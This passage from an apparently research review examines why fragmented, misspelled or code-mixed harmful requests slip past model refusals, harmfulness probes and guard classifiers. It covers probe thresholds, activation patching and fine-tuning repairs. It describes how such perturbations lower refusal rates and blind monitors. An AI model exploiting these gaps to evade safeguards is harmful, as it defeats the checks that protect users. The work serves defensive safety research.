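*HARC* shows that the harmfulness signal is not always so stable. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, one kind of successful adversarial prompt lowered only the refusal score and left the harmfulness score high, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A second kind pushed the harmfulness score below zero, and a third lowered both scores to roughly the level of harmless prompts.

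The two studies are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues claimed only that some adversarial prompts leave the harmfulness signal intact. Together they imply that researchers must measure the signal separately for each kind of altered input. The effect of fragmentation could match any of the three patterns, and severe misspellings might affect the signal differently from mild ones.

In *HARC*, the prompts that pushed harmfulness below zero raised the refusal score, yet the model complied. This result is hard to explain, but it means a refusal score at one layer is an imperfect predictor of what a model will do.

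The choice of layer also affects what a probe measures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in some of the late layers. A probe at layer 12 therefore might not distinguish the loss of one signal from the loss of the other.

*HARC* also looked for harmfulness in the model's answer by averaging the hidden states over its first 32 tokens. The signal reappeared there, even for prompts that had scored as harmless. Answers to two of the three kinds of adversarial prompt clustered with ordinary harmful answers, while answers to the third kind gave a weaker signal that still differed from that of harmless answers.

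The model may not have recognised the danger earlier, because by that point the harmful text was in its own answer and could have newly affected the hidden states. A probe on the answer could be useful for fragmented requests, since language models usually answer in normally tokenized text and the probe would not have to work on the user's fragmented words. However, it would detect the harm only after the model had begun to comply, and *HARC* did not test it on misspelled requests.

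### Layers and token positions

A harmfulness signal takes several layers to develop. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) computed a separate direction for each layer and tracked the score of the prompt's last token through the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers, and ended at about 0.4 or higher on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores of harmless prompts stayed near zero or moved up and down without a trend. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a new probe at every layer and found a similar rise in accuracy, from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

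These depths suggest that a model would rebuild most fragmented words before the harmfulness score rises, since Llama 2 7B had nearly rebuilt even six-piece words by Layer 6. The comparison is rough because the models differ. If a word took longer to rebuild, the score might rise later, and a probe in the middle layers would miss a signal that a probe in the last layers could find.

Mohammad and Bayazıt used linear discriminant analysis instead of a plain difference of means. Their method gives less weight to parts of the hidden state that vary widely among prompts of the same class:

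v ∝ S⁻¹ (mean harmful state − mean harmless state)

Here S measures the variation within the classes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that used the whole path of scores through the layers reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 86.3. The plain difference of means did nearly as well, at 85.8, and random directions reached 77.2. Harmful and harmless prompts in these datasets must therefore differ in many ways unrelated to a specific harmfulness direction, so a high score is only modest evidence that a probe has found one.

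Where a probe reads the prompt can matter more than the method. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last prompt token in three models, then placed harmful requests inside longer adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of prompts the probes flagged.

| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests alone | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
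| Same requests in longer prompts | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless questions with alarming words | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A larger probe did not reliably help. Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. A program could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and the probe flagged the request's own tokens in all of them, so the signal was present there but no longer readable at the end of the prompt.

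However, the probes also gave high scores to individual tokens in harmless text. Judging each prompt by its highest token score flagged every adversarial prompt, but also every harmless question with alarming words. Doda got better results from a statistical model that compared the whole sequence of hidden states with typical harmful and harmless sequences. It recovered 90 to 94% of the missed prompts and flagged only 6 to 15% of the harmless questions.

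Wrapping a request in other text adds material around its words but leaves them intact, whereas fragmentation changes the words' tokens. The fall from about 95% to between 64% and 87% is therefore not an estimate of the effect of misspelling. It does show that a low score at the last token is poor evidence that a signal is absent from the rest of the prompt.

### Do probes read meaning or vocabulary?

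If a probe mostly detects alarming words, breaking those words into smaller tokens should lower its score even when the model still understands the request. The probe would then underestimate how well the model's own harmfulness signal survives.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to suspect such shortcuts. Its probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84 to 100%. The probes did far worse on harmful prompts from other datasets. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on one collection of harmful questions, found only 29% of the harmful requests in a second collection and 42% in a third.

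The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of harmful requests with something innocent but kept the grammar, so a request might now ask how to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded these requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets as well as their vocabulary.

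A probe that relies on phrasing could look robust to fragmentation. If a typing error breaks up "raisins" in "Can my dog eat raisins?", the opening "Can my dog eat" still has its usual tokens, so a probe that had learned to associate this opening with danger would give nearly the same score, even though it had never used the word that makes the question risky. A probe that relied on "raisins" would lose its main clue. Neither result would be good evidence about whether the model itself had recognised the danger.

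Comparing published versions of OLMo 3 7B from throughout its training is another way to check for shortcuts. Harmfulness directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even in the untrained network, which cannot have learned what harm is. For some kinds of harm, rewording the test prompts lowered the directions' AUROC in early versions from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. After instruction training, the directions also scored well on the reworded prompts. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough for a high score on the original prompts, but the finished model seems to represent more than vocabulary.

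Other evidence suggests that probes read a mixture of the two. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of prompts in which the same alarming words appear in harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and in harmful ones. Probes on four base models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so the hidden states clearly contained more than a list of suspicious words on this test.

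The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from another source, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier scored 0.64. The probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were partly detecting how harmful a prompt sounded.

Fragmenting the alarming word in a harmless question would help show whether a probe relies on vocabulary or meaning. If "kill" were split in the question about the Python process, a vocabulary-based probe should give a lower score and, by luck, a better classification. A probe that used the meaning should already give the intact question a low score, so splitting the word should change little. Testing only harmful prompts would miss this difference, because a lower score could come from either a lost keyword or a loss of the model's harmfulness signal.

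### A shifted score and a lost signal

A correct measurement of falling scores can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a probe scores every harmful prompt +3 and every harmless prompt −3, with a threshold of 0, and fragmentation lowers all the scores by 4.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful prompts flagged at a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +3 | −3 | 100% |
| Fragmented | −1 | −7 | 0% |

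The probe now misses every fragmented harmful prompt, although the two classes are as far apart as before. Its AUROC is 1 in both rows because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless prompt in the same row. The harmfulness information has survived, and only the threshold is wrong. A threshold of −2 would classify all four groups correctly.

With a shift of 7, no single threshold would work for both intact and fragmented text, because fragmented harmful prompts would score −4, below the −3 of intact harmless ones. The system would have to detect whether a prompt was fragmented before applying a threshold.

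Probe thresholds can fail on new data. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34% of those from the other source. The probes also separated harmful from harmless prompts less well there, so a shift in their scores explains only part of the failure.

A shift might affect the chat model as well as the probe. If later layers trigger a refusal only when the harmfulness signal reaches a certain level, the signal from a fragmented request could fall below that level even though a properly adjusted probe still detects it. To test this, researchers could add 4 back along the harmfulness direction and see whether the model refuses again.

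### Probes tested on misspelled requests

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested harmfulness probes on prompts with typing errors. They trained the probes on 168,440 normally typed prompts from 29 datasets. The main probe used the final-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. The test versions had an average of 3.3 changed characters, such as a character from a neighbouring key in the last word, a misplaced capital or a full stop instead of a question mark.

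The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. However, a safety monitor has to keep false alarms rare. When the probe could flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 85.4% of harmful ones, down from 97.4%. When it could flag 5%, it caught 96.7%, down from 99.5%.

The shift was uneven, unlike the one in the example. The typical harmful prompt kept almost the same score, but scores for the worst-affected 5% fell by 0.49 or more. Scores for harmless prompts tended to rise slightly. The two classes' scores overlapped more, so moving the threshold could not restore the original performance.

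Most of the loss in detection came from the token position at which the probe read the hidden state. A typo rotated the hidden state at its own token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees in three model families, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The table shows the drop in each probe's detection rate, in percentage points, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%.

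| What the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | Every second word misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, equal weights | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, learned attention weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |

The last-token probe's performance fell more with a few errors near the end of the message than with misspellings throughout it. The opposite would be more likely if fragmented words were the main cause. Punctuation next to the token the probe reads probably explains part of the difference. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop rotated the last hidden state by 7.9 degrees, compared with 4.7 degrees for a typo ten tokens earlier.

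David and colleagues also tried moving the probe away from the errors. They added about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message, read the hidden state at the end of it, and then discarded the added text so it could not affect the answer. The new probe caught 99.3% of harmful prompts in clean text and 98.7% in text with a few errors. The small drop is good evidence that light misspelling leaves nearly all of the usable signal in the network. Training the original probe on misspelled examples helped less; it then caught 93.8%.

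The probe experiments do not isolate fragmentation, because every typo changed the text and only some changed the number of tokens in a word. The team measured the 43 to 56 degree rotation using only typos that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged. None of the experiments moved the token boundaries in correctly spelled text.

David and colleagues checked whether the models still understood the requests by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare 594 pairs of answers to clean and misspelled prompts. It rated the model's reading of the user's intention as the same in 94.6% of pairs, but the answers as equivalent in only 76.6%. Of the 294 harmful pairs, 12 changed towards refusal and 15 towards compliance. Most of the changes towards compliance occurred when every second word was misspelled. A model could therefore stop refusing without obviously misunderstanding the request. The probe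 results came from a different set of prompts, so they cannot show whether the harmfulness signal fell in those 15 cases.

Misspelling harmful keywords may have a larger effect. David and colleagues cite an experiment on four open models in which such misspellings lowered probe accuracy from about 95% to about 80%. The drop fits the idea that probes rely on vocabulary, but the models may also have failed to recognize some of the misspelled words.

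These probes can do worse on an unfamiliar type of request than on a familiar one with a few typos. When David and colleagues left one dataset out of the training and tested on it, the average AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across the different kinds of probe, even without added typos.

### An experiment with four conditions

A decisive experiment would compare harmful and harmless requests, each in an intact and a fragmented form, and confirm that the model understands all four equally well. David and colleagues come closest to this design, but they did not match their prompts for comprehension or separate the effects of new token boundaries from those of new spelling.

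The harmful and harmless requests should differ as little as possible. For example, "Can my dog eat raisins?" and "Can my dog eat carrots?" differ by one word, which determines whether the answer needs a warning. The researchers would split "raisins" and "carrots" into the same number of tokens. One version of the experiment would keep the spelling and move only the token boundaries, and another would use typing errors. Any difference in results between the versions would then come from the altered letters and the tokens they produce.

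Matching for comprehension requires a separate test of each fragmented word. The researchers could ask the model to repeat the word or explain it in a neutral sentence. They should not ask it to restate the whole harmful request, because a refusal would look like a failure to understand. If the model fails on one word, they must drop both requests in the pair. Otherwise the remaining harmful requests might be easier to read than the harmless ones. Counting pieces cannot replace this test, because words split into two pieces can differ widely in canonicity.

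The last token of the request also needs to stay the same. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the instruction explained the harmfulness scores in 71 of 75 pretraining runs. Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at that position, so a typo that changed the end of the last word could move the score for a reason unrelated to danger. Ending every request with the same separate punctuation token would remove the most obvious form of this problem. Researchers can also subtract the average score for each final token. After this correction, harmfulness scores still agreed between models trained on the same data recipe, with an average correlation of 0.74, so the direction reflects more than the final token.

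The main result would be the change in the gap between the two classes:

change = (fragmented harmful − fragmented harmless) − (intact harmful − intact harmless)

Each term is an average score. In the earlier example, the change is (−1 + 7) − (3 + 3) = 0, because fragmentation lowered both averages equally. If only the harmful prompts had fallen to −1, the change would be (−1 + 3) − (3 + 3) = −4. The researchers would also need the AUROC, because the scores in two classes can spread out and overlap even if the average gap stays the same.

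A second probe, trained on fragmented requests and tested on new words, would help to explain any loss:

| Original probe on fragmented requests | Newly trained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the classes at the old threshold | Separates them | The signal survives in its usual form |
| Separates them only at a new threshold | Separates them | The scores have shifted |
| Does not separate them | Separates them | The information is present in another form |
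| Does not separate them | Does not separate them | No linear signal at that layer and position |

Researchers should also run a classifier that sees only the text through the same tests. If it does as well as the probes, the probes' success is little evidence about the model's hidden states. Researchers should also repeat the measurements at several layers and positions, since Doda found signals at earlier tokens that were unreadable at the last one.

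Finally, the researchers would record whether the model refuses each harmful request. If it complies with a fragmented request despite a high harmfulness score, they could patch in the refusal signal from the intact version to test whether the failure lies between recognition and refusal.

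## Safety training: what it covers, where refusal fails and attempts at repair

Base models can distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones, but they learn to refuse mainly in later training. If that training contains only normally spelled requests, a model could understand a fragmented request and still fail to refuse it.

### Mismatched generalization

The general form of this idea comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a request sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization. Developers pretrain a model on far more, and more varied, text than they use for safety training, so the model gains abilities that safety training never covers. When a request relies on such an ability, the model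 can carry it out but has never learned to refuse it. As evidence, the paper reports that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, answered harmful requests written in unusual forms, though they refused the same requests in plain English.

Fragmentation looks like a case of mismatched generalization, because it adds no instruction that could compete with safety. Web text contains many typing errors, and one model tested by Zheng and colleagues kept over 90% of its performance even when every character was a separate token.

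The hypothesis can easily become circular: a refusal failed, so the training must not have covered that input. Testing it requires a measure of coverage that doesn't depend on the failure. For fragmented requests it then makes four predictions:

- Safety training data should contain few or no fragmented requests.
- Fragmentation should lower refusals by more than it lowers comprehension.
- Harmful answers should become rarer again once the text is too broken to read. If a model understands a share u of the requests and refuses a share r of those it understands, it answers u × (1 − r) of them harmfully, which is zero when u is zero.
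- Adding fragmented requests to safety training should restore refusals, even for words that were not in the new examples, and should leave harmless fragmented requests alone.

The hypothesis would be weakened if fragmentation reduced refusals and comprehension together, or if models whose safety training included many fragmented requests failed as often as models whose training included none. Wei and colleagues also expected larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because their abilities spread into new areas while safety training stays narrow. Fragmentation could instead affect larger models less, because a more capable model may reconstruct a broken word so completely that it refuses as usual.

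A lack of fragmented examples in safety training can't fully explain why refusal fails on fragmented requests. Ordinary instruction tuning also uses normally tokenized text, yet models learn from it to give helpful answers to fragmented instructions. Refusal may generalize less well because it is an exception that depends on a specific trigger, often a single word, while answering is the model's default.

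Research on AI agents shows that safe behaviour can carry over to new forms of a task, but doesn't do so reliably. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models trained to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher did about equally well on the training tasks, but those imitating the safe teacher did considerably less well on new tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found better transfer. Its agents learned to respect a limit on what they were authorized to do, and continued to do so when the permission was reworded or applied to each account separately. Neither study included fragmented text.

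### Searching the training data

Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tested the hypothesis directly on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from five families (Qwen 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). They searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets for deliberately fragmented prompts and found none. To check the search, they ran it on prompts known to be fragmented, and it found at least 99% of those as heavily fragmented as the ones in their experiments.

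If one example in 10,000 were fragmented, a random sample of 30,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. So such prompts are very rare in these datasets, if they exist at all. But the companies that made the five models also used private data, which the search could not cover. Lightly misspelled requests may also be more common, since the 99% figure applies only to heavier fragmentation.

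When harmful requests were fragmented, models in all five families often no longer began their answers with a refusal, and about half of those answers were harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why the beginning matters so much. They compared chat models with their base versions and found that safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens far more than those of later ones. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful instructions. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%.

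In the lapses without a harmful answer, the model may have misread the request, refused a sentence later or written something useless, so counting lapses alone would overstate the danger. The share of harmful answers is also a rough estimate. Li and colleagues put the uncertainty from their three judges at about 18 percentage points, although the judges agreed on which conditions were worse.

### A disrupted signal in the late layers

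Li and colleagues also used activation patching to find where fragmentation disrupts refusal, and located the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of the layers, or about the last ten in a 32-layer model. Llama 2 7B rebuilds most split words within its first seven layers. This suggests, but does not establish, that the word's meaning survives and only the refusal fails.

Patching can also point to late layers when the fault is early. Suppose a model misreads "raisins" in layer 3 when the word is fragmented. In the clean run, attention in layer 20 carries information about the risk to the dog from that word to the last position of the prompt, where the model computes its answer, and later layers turn this information into a warning. In the fragmented run, the information is missing, so no warning forms. The table shows how much of the warning returns when a researcher copies one hidden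 state from the clean run into the fragmented run.

| Position of the copied state | Copied after layer 10 | Copied after layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Last position of the prompt | 0% | 100% |
| The misread word | 100% | 0% |

The model processes the word incorrectly in layer 3, but a researcher who patched only the last position would place the fault after layer 10. The late patch works because it copies a result that the clean run has already computed. For example, copying the last position's state after the final layer always reproduces the clean run's next word, whatever went wrong earlier.

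The last position is the easiest to patch because the clean and fragmented runs don't line up token by token. To test for an early fault, researchers could copy the early-layer state at the end of the clean word to the last piece of the fragmented word. If the refusal returned, the model had not rebuilt the word properly. If it didn't, but a patch at the end of the prompt restored the refusal, a later failure would be more likely.

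A study of ordinary prompts provides a useful comparison. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one component. They used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed in a few words, copied a component's activation from the harmless run into the harmful one, and calculated

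indirect effect = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(patched) − P(harmless)|

Each P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and the bars stand for the total difference between two such sets. If that difference is 1.2 before the patch and 0.9 after, the indirect effect is 0.3. A positive value means the patch moved the output closer to the output for the harmless prompt.

In models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the effect of patching was close to zero in the middle layers, rose in the late layers and fell below zero in the last one. The late effect came mostly from the MLPs rather than attention, and was strongest for tokens in the last quarter of the prompt. These prompts had normal spelling, so a late peak is not specific to fragmentation. Weng and colleagues used another method and found the same depth, with the final quarter of the layers supplying most of the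 extra push towards refusal words after safety training. Patching would probably show a late difference between any request a model refuses and one it answers.

Ganguli and Moraffah describe their mediation intervention as replacing all of a layer's hidden states with those from the harmless run. Each layer works only with the states it receives, so a complete replacement would make the rest of the run identical to the harmless one and give the maximum indirect effect at every layer. The reported values are near zero in the middle layers, so the intervention was probably less complete than described. The measure also treats all changes in the next token alike. If the model refuses the harmful prompt, a positive value marks layers that produce the refusal rather than harmful content.

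The late location in the study by Li and colleagues could therefore mean that the model understood the meaning but failed to refuse, or that it never rebuilt the word properly.

### Requests in mixed languages

Many bilingual people mix two languages in one sentence, often with improvised spelling. Safety training may cover such text poorly too. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found that three models gave harmful answers more often when requests mixed English with any of ten other languages.

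The team then looked for the cause with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributed to the output. In one example, the score of a key word fell from 0.92 in the English version to 0.33 for its Hindi equivalent in the mixed version. Banerjee and colleagues infer that the model no longer recognized the harmful intent. However, the two scores are for different outputs, a refusal of the English request and an answer to the mixed one, and an alarming word naturally contributes more to a refusal than to an answer. The lower score could therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

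Their other experiment suggests that the effect depends on more than a single word. When the team translated only the most toxic word of an English request into Bengali, Mistral gave harmful answers in 28% of cases, compared with 64% for fully mixed requests. Mixing languages changes vocabulary, grammar and tokenization at once, so the results can't show how much of the effect comes from fragmentation.

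*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) tested harmfulness probes at each layer of Llama 3 8B on prompts that combined mixed language with informal spelling. Probes trained on normal English were about 99% accurate on these prompts in layers 7 to 17, but fell to about 50% from layer 24. This fits the idea that information about harmfulness survives in the middle layers and is lost later. But the low accuracy could also come from a shift in the probes' scores, with the information still present. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset than the harmful ones, so the probes may have learned differences in topic and style.

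### Fine-tuning and preference training

If missing examples cause the failure, developers should be able to fix it by adding them. They have two common ways to do so. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on requests paired with refusals lowers the loss

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and yₜ is the answer's token number t. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. The model thus learns to make each token of the refusal more likely, but it sees no example of a bad answer.

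Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, a preferred one (c) and a rejected one (d). For a harmful request, c could be a refusal and d a compliant answer. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(c) / p₀(c)) − log(p(d) / p₀(d))])

p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability before this training began. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the compliant answer, the bracket equals log 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

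Li and colleagues tried to repair the models with both DPO and SFT, training 55 versions in all. No DPO setting produced a fix that held up across random seeds and sets of prompts. This result covers the three of five model families in which the team had ruled out differences in the number of prompts as an explanation. SFT on fragmented prompts closed the gap in three of the five families, but only because the models became more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones.

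DPO may have failed because its loss scores the answer as a whole, while a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe this mismatch as a general weakness of DPO and similar methods. Nobody has shown that it explains the results on fragmented requests.

Li and colleagues conclude that including fragmented examples in safety training is necessary for a repair but not sufficient. Their experiments support "not sufficient" for the method they used, LoRA with rank 16, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, these contain less than 1% as many numbers as the original. Training the whole model might work better. "Necessary" is harder to support, because it would mean that no method succeeds without such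 examples.

Aswal and Jaiswal froze the first layers of Llama 3 8B and trained the rest to respond to altered prompts as the original model responds to the English versions. Harmful answers fell from 46% to 22%. The method needs no new refusals because the original model's responses to the English prompts serve as examples. It still needs altered prompts, however, and the test counted only answers to harmful requests.

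### Harmless fragmented prompts as a test

Training can easily teach a model to refuse anything misspelled. Suppose a developer adds fragmented harmful requests, all followed by refusals, to an ordinary training set:

| Request | Intact | Fragmented |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless | Answer | No examples |

When safety training data contain no harmless fragmented prompts, the rules "refuse if the request is harmful" and "refuse if the request is harmful or fragmented" fit the data equally well. The second may be easier to learn because unusual tokens are simple to detect. Only harmless fragmented prompts distinguish the two rules, so they are needed in training to teach the right one and in testing to check which one the model has learned.

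The difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless fragmented requests matters more than either rate alone. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 90% of the harmless ones hardly distinguishes between them. A model that refuses 80% and 5% is far better at recognizing harm, although it would score lower on a test of only harmful requests. The first model would be close to useless for people with dyslexia or little practice in the language. Li and colleagues propose a paired test called Conv-Benign to distinguish a selective repair from a general rise in refusals.

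Work on other kinds of over-refusal suggests how to create training examples in which a model answers harmless fragmented requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with harmless prompts that look like attempts to trick the model. Its method samples four answers to each prompt from the model and, if at least one is not a refusal, uses such an answer as a training example. An 8-billion-parameter model refused these prompts 17.5% of the time, and the method found a usable answer for 91% of them. The same method should work for harmless fragmented requests, because models usually answer them already.

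More varied data may also help. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) increased its training set from about 500 to 3,000 examples, and over-refusal nearly disappeared. The paper suggests that the larger set covered more kinds of harmful and harmless requests.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training Llama 3.1 8B on more bare refusals ("I can't help with that") made it reject more harmless prompts. After 256 bare refusals, the model answered 48% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that contain alarming words. After 2,048, it answered only 16%. When the training examples gave the reasons for refusing, without the refusal itself, the model answered 71% after 1,024 examples and still complied with no more than 3% of harmful requests. A repair for fragmented requests could likewise train the model on answers that name the danger in normal spelling.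 The model would then have to identify what makes the request harmful, and could not simply react to odd tokens.

Some developers have moved away from training on refusals alone. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking for "safe completion", which is based on whether the answer is safe and allows partial help. Such a model may handle fragmented requests differently, because its answer is made of normal tokens even when the request is not. Tests that check for a refusal at the start of the answer would also be poorly suited to it.

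### Varied segmentation during training

Developers could instead vary the segmentation of all their training text, harmful and harmless. Fragmentation would then not predict whether the model should refuse, so training would not encourage the model to rely on it. If different segmentations of a word led to similar hidden states, refusals learned on one should carry over to the others.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* gives some evidence that fine-tuning on varied segmentations helps a model understand fragmented text. A one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned normally on puzzles about the letters in words, scored 94% with canonical tokens and 29.8 points lower with random segmentation. Fine-tuning on varied segmentations almost eliminated that drop and left accuracy on canonical tokens about the same. When the researchers searched for the most damaging segmentation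 of each question, the normally fine-tuned model's score fell to 6.1%, while the best model trained on varied segmentations scored 69.6%.

Methods that chose evenly among all possible segmentations gave better protection than a method that repeatedly splits tokens in two. Repeated splitting cannot produce "re" + "vol" + "ution", for example, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Varying the segmentation only in ten solved examples placed before the question, without any training, helped much less.

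All these tests used multiple-choice questions, and none measured refusals. Letter puzzles may also exaggerate the benefit, because they depend directly on how a word is split. The multilingual study found that training Qwen3-8B on varied segmentations raised its scores on general questions but left its relative loss unchanged. The method also varies only the token boundaries, so the training data would contain "raisins" split in many ways but never the misspelling "raisns". Misspellings would have to be included as well.

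### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which could help with fragmented requests. If the model begins by restating the request, it will usually use normal spelling and tokens, and the later steps can work with the restated words. Writing out a cleaned version did help models solve arithmetic problems in heavy noise. With keyboard slips, however, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on than off.

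On normally written requests, reasoning has a limited effect on whether a model refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A probe on the hidden state of the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself predicted almost nothing, so the signal came from what the model had already computed about the prompt. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

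Switching reasoning on did not change the usual outcome for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three models tended to comply more with both, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to refuse more.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, were more favourable about the influence of reasoning, finding that a model's chain of thought affects whether it refuses. They had four models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains. In one smaller model, one opening sentence could consistently lead to refusal while another with nearly the same meaning consistently led to compliance.

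The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A probe can predict most outcomes from the prompt even if the chain of thought determines the uncertain ones, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included borderline prompts. Both studies found that the outcome is often settled early in the chain, so restating a fragmented request would help most in the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome of uncertain cases settled more gradually, so a later correction might still change it.

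Training can make reasoning more useful for safety. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) combined reasoning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring the answers it tries. The combination balanced safety and over-refusal better than either part alone. Supervised fine-tuning did worse, even with reasoning, because the model fitted the training prompts too closely. This may also partly explain why fine-tuning on fragmented prompts failed. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), models that learned to reflect before refusing turned down fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also reports less over-refusal in a model trained to explore unsafe ideas in its reasoning and then return to a safe answer.

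Ri and colleagues, however, tested several existing training methods of this kind and found that most of the gain in safety came from refusing more often, with little sign of better deliberation. None of these studies used fragmented requests, so it is still unknown whether reasoning restores a model's recognition of harm in such requests.

Researchers could start testing this with a harmless example. Suppose a model reads a misspelled "raisins" in the question about the dog, restates it correctly in its reasoning and then warns the user. Researchers could replace the restated word with "carrots" and let the model continue from there. If the warning disappeared, it depended on the restatement. Otherwise, the model had already recognized the danger from the fragments.

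## Deployed safety classifiers and input filters

Companies that run chat services rarely rely on the chat model's refusals alone. Many add a guard model to screen messages before the chat model answers, or to check the answer afterwards. A fragmented request does harm only if it gets past both models, so the risk depends on how often each one fails and whether they fail on the same requests.

### Why a guard can misread what the chat model understands

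Guards are usually smaller than the models they protect, mainly because of cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every message with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. Smaller models also handle fragmentation less well, as the arithmetic tests with single-character tokens showed.

Guards also learn from a much narrower range of text than chat models do, because developers train them on labelled prompts. If those prompts have normal spelling, the guard may never learn to apply its labels to text with unusual spelling.

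The third difference is the tokenizer. Suppose the chat model uses the toy tokenizer from the first section, which learned the merges l+o, lo+w and e+r, while the guard's tokenizer learned e+r, w+er and o+wer.

| Text | Chat model receives | Guard receives |
|---|---|---|
| lower | low, er | l, ower |
| lowr | low, r | l, o, w, r |
| lpwer | l, p, w, er | l, p, wer |

Both tokenizers split the correct spelling into two tokens. The chat model's tokenizer keeps the familiar piece "low" in "lowr", while the guard's splits the word into four single letters. The guard's tokenizer does slightly better on "lpwer".

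### Fifteen guards and altered prompts

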